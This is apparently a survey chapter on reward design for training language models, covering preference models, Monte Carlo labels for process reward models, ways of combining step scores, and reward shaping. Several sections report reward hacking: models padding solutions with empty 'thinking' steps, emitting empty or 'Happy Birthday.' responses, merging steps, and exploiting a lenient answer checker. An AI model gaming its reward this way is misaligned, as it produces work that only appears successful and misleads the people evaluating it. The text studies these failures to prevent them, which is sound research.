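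Training people to answer according to the assumed model did not always lead to better agents. People trained to judge by partial return gave answers that fitted the partial return model much better than the control group's, but reward functions learned from them produced near-optimal behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble with constants, since few of the clips ended early. Adding 50 computer-labelled comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early improved the results. The partial return algorithm did better on answers from people trained to judge by regret, perhaps because it was learning their optimal advantages.

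### Whether steering changes what the answers measure

The training may have changed people's answers partly by teaching them more about the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept this possibility but expect the effect to be small. They note that everyone in the analysis had passed a test on the task, and argue that a better understanding of the rewards should have made people's answers fit both models better. But people trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did.

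The steered answers may no longer express what people want. The researchers say they change only how people turn their goals into choices, not the goals themselves. They could check the results in the delivery task because they had given everyone the same goal. In most applications nobody knows the person's reward function, so nobody could check whether a new question had left out something the person cares about. Someone who answers a question about "immediate outcomes" may ignore a danger just after the end of the clip, as with the car heading for the wall.

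Participants' opinions suggest that this risk is greater for partial return. After the training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People trained on partial return had learned to give answers they often disagreed with. Such answers can still be useful if the algorithm interprets them as partial returns, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the person's overall verdict on a clip.

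### Other ways to count what happens after a clip

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best available decision, but Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the best policy. In their model, a person adds the rewards in the clip to a rough estimate of the reward the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way. Suppose a clip ends one step from the goal, at a point where the agent always turns around. V* is high there because a good agent would finish, but a person who has watched this agent would expect little further reward. Assmus and colleagues used this model of human judgement to derive a training method that needs no reward model, and tested the method on simulated robots and a language model.

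Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, leave open how people form their expectations. They propose that people compare bootstrapped returns:

bootstrapped return = sum of rewards + V(last state)

Here V is the return the person expects after the clip, and that expectation may be wrong. Unlike regret, the bootstrapped return does not subtract the value of the first state. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, two clips might each show two optimal steps, one starting three steps from the goal and the other ten. Both have a regret of 0, but with accurate expectations their bootstrapped returns are −3 and −10, so people who judge by bootstrapped return should prefer the clip that starts closer to the goal.

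*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model, with V set to V*, to describe choices that depend on anticipated as well as actual rewards. If people choose this way but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, it may reward things that are only useful for getting something else. For example, someone might prefer a clip in which an agent picks up a key, because the key opens a door. The algorithm could then learn that keys are valuable in themselves, and the agent might collect keys and never open the door.

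The experiments with the delivery van barely distinguish these models. When outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same cell, regret and a bootstrapped return with accurate expectations make identical predictions. The tunnels could distinguish regret from the change in expected return, but in the control group regret predicted 65.9% of choices correctly and the change in expected return predicted 67.8%, a difference of about ten choices out of 500.

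## Labelling reasoning steps by whether they lead to the right answer

As with a clip, people can judge a step in a written solution by itself or by what is likely to follow from it. In mathematics, a designer can estimate what follows without human judges. A language model continues the solution from that step several times, and a program counts how many continuations end in the right answer. The designer uses these counts as labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only its final answer.

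The counts measure whether this model can still reach the answer from a given step, which often differs from whether the step is correct. A model may notice a mistake and recover from it, or fail to finish a hard problem even when every step so far is correct. How a designer turns counts into labels therefore affects which steps the reward model learns to reject.

### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model, and released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. Neutral covered steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. This label let the researchers decide later whether to count such steps as right or wrong. They tried both,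 found little difference, and counted them as right.

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, particularly for problems that few people can solve. Most later projects have used automatic labels for at least part of their data.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team first used the standard automatic method, Monte Carlo labelling. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers and had language models write six to eight solutions to each. They split the solutions into steps at the blank lines, and had a model write eight continuations from each step. There are two common ways to turn the results into a label:

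soft label = continuations with the right answer / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution has five steps, and the continuations from them reach the right answer 6, 5, 1, 0 and 2 times out of eight:

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Hard label if everything after the first 0 counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
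| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The model's chances fall sharply at step 3, but the hard label is still 1 because one continuation succeeded. Step 5 is harder to interpret. It may have repaired a mistake in step 4, or step 4 may have been fine and its eight continuations all failed by chance, which would happen about 43% of the time if each had a 10% chance of success.

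The last column applies a first-error rule, which counts every step after the first mistake as wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead removed the steps after the first 0 from the training data, so step 5 would have no label. Designers face the same choice when a trainer gives no feedback, because they can treat the silence as disapproval or as no data.

### Comparing a step with the one before

Soft labels depend heavily on how hard the problem is. A good step might get 0.9 on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with relative progress estimation, which divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it. The step gets a 1 if the ratio is at least 0.8 and a 0 otherwise. Once a success rate reaches 0, all later rates in that solution count as 0.

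If the model solves the problem in the example half of the time when it starts from scratch, the labels are:

- step 1: 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, so 1
- step 2: 0.625 / 0.75 = 0.83, so 1
- step 3: 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2, so 0
- step 4: 0 / 0.125 = 0, so 0
- step 5: 0, because it comes after the first 0

The first error has moved from step 4 to step 3. With only eight continuations, one more failure after step 2 would have lowered that step's ratio to 0.67 and its label to 0. Zhao and colleagues therefore use 64 continuations per step for a problem like this one, and 128 if the model solves the problem less than 10% of the time.

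They also tried subtracting the earlier success rate instead of dividing by it. The difference estimates the step's advantage, which is the quantity COACH assumes trainers are judging. In the example, steps 2 and 4 both have a difference of −0.125, although step 2 leaves the model likely to succeed and step 4 leaves it with no successes. No threshold on the difference can separate the two steps, but their ratios are far apart.

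### Hard and soft labels before and after filtering

Zhang and colleagues compared labels by training process reward models on them and testing the models in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, a language model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the reward model picks the one with the highest product of step scores. The result is the percentage of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven sets of problems. ProcessBench uses human labels to test whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so a model that approves everything scores 0.

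With about three million solutions and no filtering, hard and soft labels both led to an average F1 of 40.2. A model trained on the much smaller PRM800K reached an F1 of 56.5. In best-of-8 selection, hard labels led to 65.5% and soft labels to 64.4%, both below the 66.2% from picking the most common of the eight answers without a reward model.

The researchers then tried consensus filtering. They used a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to look for the first wrong step in each solution. They kept a solution only if the model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This cut the three million solutions to 1.5 million. Results improved with both kinds of label, but hard labels now gave substantially better results than soft ones on both tests.

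Zhang and colleagues think that errors in the unfiltered labels had hidden this difference. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving many correct steps a label below 1 makes it harder for the model to tell right from wrong. The filter may also favour hard labels. It checks where the first 0 falls, which verifies every hard label up to that point, but it doesn't check the fractions used as soft labels. After filtering, two steps that the judge considers correct both have a hard label of 1, while their soft labels might be 0.25 and 1.

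The researchers varied the share of a step's eight continuations that must succeed for the step to get a hard label of 1. As they raised this threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 on the three million solutions, results on both tests fell. They recommend giving a step a 0 only if all eight continuations fail. A higher threshold gives a 0 to more of the wrong steps that a model recovered from, but also to correct steps on problems that the model rarely solves.

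Relative progress estimation is stricter than this rule but avoids that side effect, because a model that solves a problem one time in eight can keep that success rate throughout a correct solution. When Zhao and colleagues compared the rules on ProcessBench, the hard label gave an average F1 of 73.2, and the ratio gave 75.2 with a threshold of 0.8. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered the score to 72.3. The three versions that used differences scored between 74.1 and 74.3. These scores are much higher than those above mainly because GenPRM analyses each step in writing and runs code to check it before judging it.

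The two-point lead is weak evidence for the ratio. The researchers compared several thresholds on the same benchmark they reported results on, so some of the lead may come from picking the best one. They also used 32 to 128 continuations per step, which makes the ordinary hard label more lenient. If a model has a 2% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is about 15% with eight continuations and about 73% with 64.

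The filter further complicates the comparison. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution in which any label differed from a judge's, about 51% of the data. All the remaining labels therefore match the judge's, whatever rule produced them. If they filtered the data this way for each rule, the choice of rule affected only which solutions remained.

### Human, model-judged and Monte Carlo labels

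Zhang and colleagues also compared Monte Carlo labels with labels from people and from a language model acting as a judge. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on four datasets. Math-Shepherd is a public dataset with Monte Carlo labels, and the next two rows use identical solutions with different labels:

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
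| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Excluding Math-Shepherd, the labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences are small in best-of-8 accuracy but larger on ProcessBench, where human labels gave the best result with the least data. The human labels covered only solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, but the model trained on them also did best on the harder olympiad problems.

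Consensus filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000.

The tests give different results because best-of-8 selection checks only the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench includes 521 such solutions. The model trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 3.8% of them and the model trained on human labels in 38.2%, averaged over four sets of problems. Finding these errors does not help a reward model in best-of-8 selection and can lower its score, because the model may reject a solution with the right answer.

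The results on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, show that Monte Carlo labels can fail in opposite ways. The model trained on Math-Shepherd recognised 93.8% of the correct solutions but found only 7.4% of the errors. The model trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels found 12.7% of the errors and wrongly reported a mistake in more than half of the correct solutions. One would expect such false alarms if many correct steps on hard problems had been labelled 0 because the continuations failed.

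The best way to combine step scores also depends on what the labels measure. Zhang and colleagues selected solutions better using the product or minimum of the step scores for models trained on human or judge labels, and using the last step's score for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. If the scores estimate the chance of eventually getting the right answer, and every step of a five-step solution scores 0.5, that chance is 50% throughout. Multiplying the scores gives about 3%, because it counts the same uncertainty five times. The same choice of how to combine scores arises when they are used to train a reasoning model.

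The team used hard labels and consensus filtering for its final models. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had filtered its data. In best-of-8 selection it scored 67.6%, 1.4 points better than picking the most common answer.

### A case where soft labels did better

*MM-PRM* (2025) reports the opposite result for mathematics problems with images. The team generated about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 school problems, without human labels or a judge. They trained one reward model on soft labels and another on hard labels, which were 1 if any continuation had succeeded. They then used each model to choose among 16 solutions to each of 500 test problems, with six ways of combining the step scores.

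Soft labels did better with all six. When the team averaged the step scores, the chosen answers were right 43.0% of the time with soft labels and 34.4% with hard labels. The model that wrote the solutions was right 33.9% of the time without any selection, so hard labels barely helped. When the team used the lowest step score instead, soft labels led by only 37.4% to 36.8%, or three problems out of 500.

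The two projects measured different things, which could explain part of the disagreement. A soft label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what matters when choosing among finished solutions, and the *MM-PRM* team did not test whether its models could find errors. This difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because Zhang's team found hard labels better for choosing solutions too, slightly before filtering and clearly afterwards.

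A more likely reason is that *MM-PRM* did not filter out wrong hard labels. Its hard labels may have been unusually poor because half of its 10,000 problems were multiple-choice. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right, so at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time, and the step then gets a hard label of 1 however bad it is. A soft label would be about 0.25, which still distinguishes guessing from a solution that is going well. Training separate models on the multiple-choice and fill-in questions would show whether this matters.

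Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, also chose soft labels, but did not base this choice on a comparison with hard ones. They argue that a label near 0 or 1 gives the reward model a strong signal, while a label near 0.5 has less influence on training. To make the fractions more accurate, their method starts with six continuations per step and adds more where the results are mixed, up to 32. Steps with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 continuations on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

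Sampling more continuations makes the estimated success rate more precise, but it doesn't help determine whether the step is correct. A step from which half of all continuations reach the right answer would still be labelled about 0.5 after a million samples, even if it contained no mistake.

### Correcting the labels

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied when Monte Carlo labels put the first error in the wrong place. They compared labels from four language models with human annotations on 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. They also measured how often each model solved the problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence.

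When a model rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to put the first error too early, because its continuations failed even from correct steps. Other labels put the error too late because the model could recover from mistakes. For the stronger Qwen models, these late labels were concentrated on problems that the model usually solved. On such problems, the first step labelled 0 was often only a few steps after the real error.

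SCAN (self-denoising Monte Carlo annotation) uses these patterns to choose data and labels. It keeps only problems that the model solves fairly often, and accepts solutions with the right answer without checking their steps. It samples continuations only for solutions with a wrong answer. In these solutions, it uses soft labels for the two steps before the first 0, where the real error may be, and hard labels for earlier steps. It divides each soft label by the model's self-confidence and caps the result at 1, so that labels from weak and strong models are easier to compare.

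In the earlier example, with a self-confidence of 0.5, step 1 gets a hard label of 1. Step 2 gets 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25, which SCAN caps at 1. Step 3 gets 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25, and step 4 gets 0. Step 3 would count as a definite error under relative progress estimation and as correct under an ordinary hard label.

Ding and colleagues report that their method raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters produced the first 101,000 training examples, using about 6% of the compute that ordinary Monte Carlo labelling needs. A reward model trained on these examples performed about as well as one trained on PRM800K. After the team added 97,000 examples from two other models, it did better than that model on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection.

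In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human ones and found that between 61% and 67% were correct, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models did not produce more accurate labels, partly because a better model more often reaches the right answer even after a wrong step.

Their first correction deals with these recoveries. Another language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised the accuracy of the labels to between 67% and 71%.

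The second correction is meant mainly for correct steps whose continuations failed. The researchers train a reward model on the labels and use it to score the same steps again. Where the score differs from the label by more than 0.3, it replaces the label. They then train a new model and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. A hard label of 0 can become 0.8, for example, so the final dataset contains both whole numbers and fractions. However, a reward model may replace a correct label with a wrong score, which is then used as training data.

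Tests on ProcessBench suggest that the corrections removed more errors than they introduced. With 128,000 solutions, the average F1 was 30.4 for ordinary hard labels, 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both. The accuracies reported with the 44.3 imply a score closer to 47, which would mean the first correction accounts for slightly more of the gain.

One test solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on ordinary labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the first correction and to 35.8 after both. In another solution, the ordinary model gave a correct conversion from base 3 only 40.3, and both corrected models gave it about 90.

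As in the Qwen team's experiments, the corrections improved error detection more than answer selection. In a best-of-8 test with a different language model and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary labels to 75.9% with both corrections. Picking the most common answer scored 75.8%. Xie and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the corrected scores as rewards for training a reasoning model.

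## Adding up step scores when training a reasoning model

A designer can use a process reward model's step scores as rewards to train the language model that writes the solutions. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up step scores teaches a model to collect well-scored steps without solving the problem, and that training should instead maximise the lowest step score, a method they call PURE.

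### The sum and the minimum

If the n steps of a solution score r₁ to rₙ, the two learning objectives are

sum: r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

minimum: min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Suppose solution A has four steps that each score 0.8, while solution B has nine steps that each score 0.6 and one that scores −0.5. With γ at 1, A's scores add up to 3.2 and B's to 4.9, so the sum favours B, although one of its steps is probably wrong. The lowest step score is 0.8 for A and −0.5 for B, so using the minimum favours A.

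Standard training code adds up rewards. Cheng and colleagues left the code alone and changed the rewards, multiplying each score by a softmax weight that is larger for lower scores:

new rᵢ = wᵢ · rᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

The weights sum to 1, so the new rewards add up to a weighted average of the original scores. The lower the temperature T, the more weight the lowest score gets. At T = 0.1, the value in the paper's main experiments, each good step in B has a weight proportional to e⁻⁶, about 0.0025, and the bad step's is proportional to e⁵, about 148. The bad step gets more than 99.9% of the weight, and B's new rewards add up to about −0.4998. In A, each of the four steps gets a quarter of the weight and a new reward of 0.2, for a total of 0.8. At T = 1, the bad step in B would get only 25% of the weight and the total would be 0.32. As T grows further, the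 total approaches the unweighted average.

Each step's return counts only the rewards from that step onwards. If the bad step in B is the sixth, the first six steps each have a return of about −0.5 and the last four have a return of about 0. Training therefore discourages both the mistake and the five good steps before it. Cheng and colleagues justify this by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the mistake.

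### Length and mistaken scores

B's higher sum depends on where zero is on the scoring scale. Positive scores favour longer solutions, as any bonus per step does. If the designer subtracts 0.6 from every score, A sums to 0.8 and B to −1.1, which reverses their order. The minimums both fall by 0.6, so their order stays the same.

Adding a step can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so using the minimum as the reward gives a model no reason to pad its solutions. It can favour short solutions, though, particularly when the reward model makes mistakes. If the reward model gave a very low score to 2% of correct steps at random, about 8% of correct four-step solutions would contain such a score, compared with about 55% of correct 40-step solutions. A single mistaken score would then determine the reward for the whole solution. When the scores are summed instead, one extra step worth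 0.6 makes up for a mistaken −0.5, but it also makes up for a −0.5 given to a real error.

### Training on each objective

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH benchmark: Qwen2.5-7B and two versions specialised in mathematics, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They compared rewards from the reward model's step scores alone, from verified final answers alone (1 if right, 0 otherwise), and from step scores plus verified answers for a tenth of the problems.

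The larger mathematics model collapsed at update 25 when it was trained on the sum of the step scores, with or without the verified answers. It learned to write "thinking" steps without solving the problem. One response in the paper lists seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculates anything.

In another example, a solution has three thinking steps with high scores, followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. The sum of scores from each thinking step to the end is positive, while the sum from each solving step to the end is negative. Training on the sum therefore makes the thinking more likely and the solving less likely. Training on the minimum makes every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

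The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Sum of step scores, at update 80 | – | about 30% | – |
| Minimum step score | 45.6% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Verified answers | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Minimum plus 10% verified answers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

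The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the larger mathematics model trained on the minimum step score alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%. Training on step scores therefore worked about as well as training on verified answers for that model. It also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

The 53.3% average is higher than the other models' averages almost entirely because of AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The model trained on both kinds of reward solved 33 of them, while the models trained on only one kind solved 24 each. On the other four benchmarks, the three models' averages were within a point of each other. The scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't show what happened later in training.

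### Failures under the minimum

Training on the minimum step score alone also failed eventually. At update 270, the larger mathematics model's reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment that used only step scores. The models had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it can give a harmless opening a high score. If the response ends there, no later step can lower the minimum.

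A different failure came from the baseline, an average that the algorithm subtracts to compare solutions to the same problem. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average step score at every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to leave out the blank lines that separated steps, so that the whole solution counted as one step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by applying the baseline to each token, the small unit of text a language model writes, instead of to each step.

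Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems stabilized training on the minimum step score in the main experiments. In a separate run with doubled step rewards, however, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365. The program that checked final answers had begun to mark some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates.

### Later tests of the minimum

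*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used PURE's code to train the same three language models, with three random seeds each. The results cast doubt on how far taking the minimum step score and adding a few verified answers can stabilise training. With a new reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels, all three language models ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, even with verified answers for 10% of the data. The larger mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. The smaller one collapsed sooner with verified answers than without them.

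The researchers also trained a reward model on the same solutions, replacing the human labels with the probabilities that a language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. With this reward model, both mathematics models finished training without signs of the problem. Qwen2.5-7B still failed, but later and less severely, writing one correct step and then stopping. All these runs used the minimum, so the difference came from the reward model.

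Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, provide better evidence for the minimum because they changed only how they combined the scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions, using either the minimum or the mean step score as the reward. Training with the minimum raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. With the mean, accuracy eventually fell 0.9 points below its starting level, although the reward approached its maximum of 1. Unlike a sum, a mean cannot grow without limit, but a bad step barely lowers it when there are many good ones. The comparison covers one dataset and does not include the sum.

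Fan and colleagues also gave a response a reward of 0 if a program could not extract an answer from it. This rule removes the reward for empty responses without requiring anyone to know the right answers.

Another remedy is to stop using step scores partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on agents trained to edit video with rewards for both steps and the final result. When the step rewards kept a fixed weight, 44.1% of runs were cut short by a limit, compared with 0.3% when only the final result was rewarded. The agents had probably used up their budget on inspecting and reflecting, which earned step rewards. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

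### Other ways to combine step scores

The problem with summing step scores was known before PURE. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on summed step scores plus a reward for the right final answer. The model learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and did worse than one trained on the final-answer reward alone. In one solution, such steps scored as little as 0.12 each, but the return reached 146.42.

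Gao and colleagues kept the sum but changed the scores in two ways. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

new r = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.6, A's total is 0 and B's is −1.1. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, but every bad step still lowers it, whereas the minimum depends only on the worst step. The paper's Delta method uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most scores cancel in the total, as the utilities did for the Playhouse agents. Both methods made training more stable.

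Multiplying the scores is another option if every score is a probability. This penalises length even when all steps are equally good. Four steps at 0.9 give 0.66, and ten give 0.35. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a designer can add up log-probabilities without rewarding padding.

Using only the last step's score removes the direct effect of a solution's length on the reward. The Qwen team found, when choosing among solutions, that this method suits scores that estimate the chance of a right answer.

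Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (*Rewarding Progress*, 2024) reward each step for its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of success. They estimate this by having a second language model, the prover, finish the solution. Suppose the prover succeeds 90% of the time both before and after a step that merely restates the question. The step would earn 0.9 if the reward were the chance of success, but its progress is 0. The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak, because a prover that almost always or almost never succeeds will show little progress at any step.

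Setlur and colleagues reward a right final answer and add a reward for each step's progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. If a step's return also included all later progress, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the chance of success before that step. On average, the model would then learn nothing more than it does from the final-answer reward alone. Their method improved accuracy by more than 6% over training with a reward model that scores only the final answer.

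Later work applied these ideas to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) used the estimated chance of success as the step score. In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% as training continued, although its step rewards kept rising. *AgentPRM* (2025) combined the chance of success with progress.

### Choosing finished solutions

Designers also use step scores to choose among finished solutions, where the way they combine the scores often matters less than it does in training. When Gadetsky and colleagues picked the best of eight solutions with their label-free reward model, using the last score or the product changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point for each of four language models. Their two reward models also scored 60.0% and 60.1% in a best-of-8 test, although one caused much worse failures in training.

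A language model that has not trained on the scores has no particular tendency to write empty or padded solutions, so the reward model rarely has to reject them. Training on the scores searches for whatever scores highest and makes it more common.

When training works, it can improve accuracy more than using the reward model to pick among an untrained model's responses. Fan and colleagues trained their Llama model on the test questions without using the answers, then took the most common of its 16 responses to each question. Average accuracy across four medical datasets was 74.9%, compared with 70.0% when the same reward model picked from the untrained model's 16 responses. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, picking was more accurate (63.3%) than training (61.4%). Fan and colleagues suggest that a weak model may be unable to learn better reasoning from the scores, while picking needs only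 one good solution among the 16.

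## Rescaling a reward model's score and spreading it over tokens

A reward model fitted to comparisons of whole answers usually gives a chatbot in training one score per answer. Designers rarely use this score unchanged. They may subtract a reference value (centring), cap extreme values (clipping), divide by a standard deviation or apply a nonlinear function. They usually also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they must decide how to divide the result among the tokens.

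### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as training moves the answers away from those. The drift penalty limits this movement:

learning objective = average score − β · KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm usually charges it token by token:

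penalty for a token = β · ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and at β = 0.1 the token receives a penalty of about 0.07. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a known formula for the best policy under this objective:

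probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability · e^(score/β)

If two answers to the same prompt start out equally likely and score 3 and 2, the best policy at β = 1 gives the first answer about 2.7 times the probability of the second. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000.

Subtracting the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because the number cancels in the formula. It also doesn't favor longer or shorter answers, since it is subtracted once per answer rather than at every step. Dividing every score by 10 has the same effect as making β ten times larger. Clipping scores at 5 gives an answer that scored 6 the same reward as one that scored 60.

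Training for reasoning models often uses a program to check answers instead of a learned reward model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the drift penalty in this setting because a rule-based checker doesn't become less accurate as the model drifts. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the starting model. But checkers can still fail on unusual text, as in the PURE run, where a program began to accept long, repetitive solutions.

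### Curves that keep the order of answers

An increasing curve never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose training could produce either of two policies, and the curve is the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Policy | Score on prompt 1 | Score on prompt 2 | Raw total | Total after σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76 |
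| B | 6 | −1 | 5 | 1.00 + 0.27 = 1.27 |

B leads on raw scores. The curve makes B's excellent first answer worth only slightly more than A's good one, which is no longer enough to make up for B's poor second answer.

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt and is penalized for drift, so it has to trade improvements on one prompt against improvements on another. The curve affects how much each improvement counts in that trade. If the model could choose each answer separately and without that penalty, it would take B's answer to the first prompt and A's answer to the second, with or without the curve.

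The zero point now matters too. If all four scores were 5 points lower, B would win after the curve by 0.73 to 0.09. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, as was also true for clips, and it may differ from prompt to prompt. A designer therefore has to choose one before applying a curve.

Wang and colleagues choose it with a reference answer. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they want the trained model to write the answers that the starting model would write if it wrote only good ones. Combined with the formula for the best policy, this goal leads to one particular curve:

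new score = ln σ(score − reference score)

Far below the reference, the new score rises almost linearly with the original score, and above the reference it quickly flattens. Raising an answer's original score from 4 points below the reference to the reference adds about 3.3 to the new score. The next 4 points add 0.67, and the 4 after that add less than 0.02.

The difference is large for answers that are already very good. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, even though a reward model can hardly tell such answers apart reliably. Training with the curve multiplies it by 1.01.

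Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated score that 85% of the starting model's answers to the prompt fall below. A larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2 both rated the models trained with the curve higher at every level of drift.

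These models also relied less on shortcuts that models trained on raw scores had learned, such as formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor or a lawyer. Centring alone made no difference, as the formula predicts, and applying the curve without centring gave worse results than raw scores.

### Preference as reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm:

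new reward = σ(score − score of a reference answer)

Preference as reward (PAR) replaces the reward model's score for an answer with the probability, according to the reward model, that the answer would beat a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability from the scores of the two answers. The reference is the starting model's own answer to the same prompt, and if there are several references, PAR averages the probabilities.

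PAR rests on two design principles. The first is that the reward should have fixed limits. PPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments, trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and very large rewards make returns harder to predict. A theorem in the paper shows that if every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The experiments set γ to 0.999, which makes this limit a million, so it is very loose. But only the last token receives the PAR reward, so if we ignore the drift penalty, the return lies between 0 and 1 and its variance is at most 0.25.

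The second principle is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. Training starts from the model that wrote the references, so centred scores begin near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. Levelling off helps because high scores are less reliable. The reward model's predicted chance that a response beats the reference closely matched a separate judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but less so above that.

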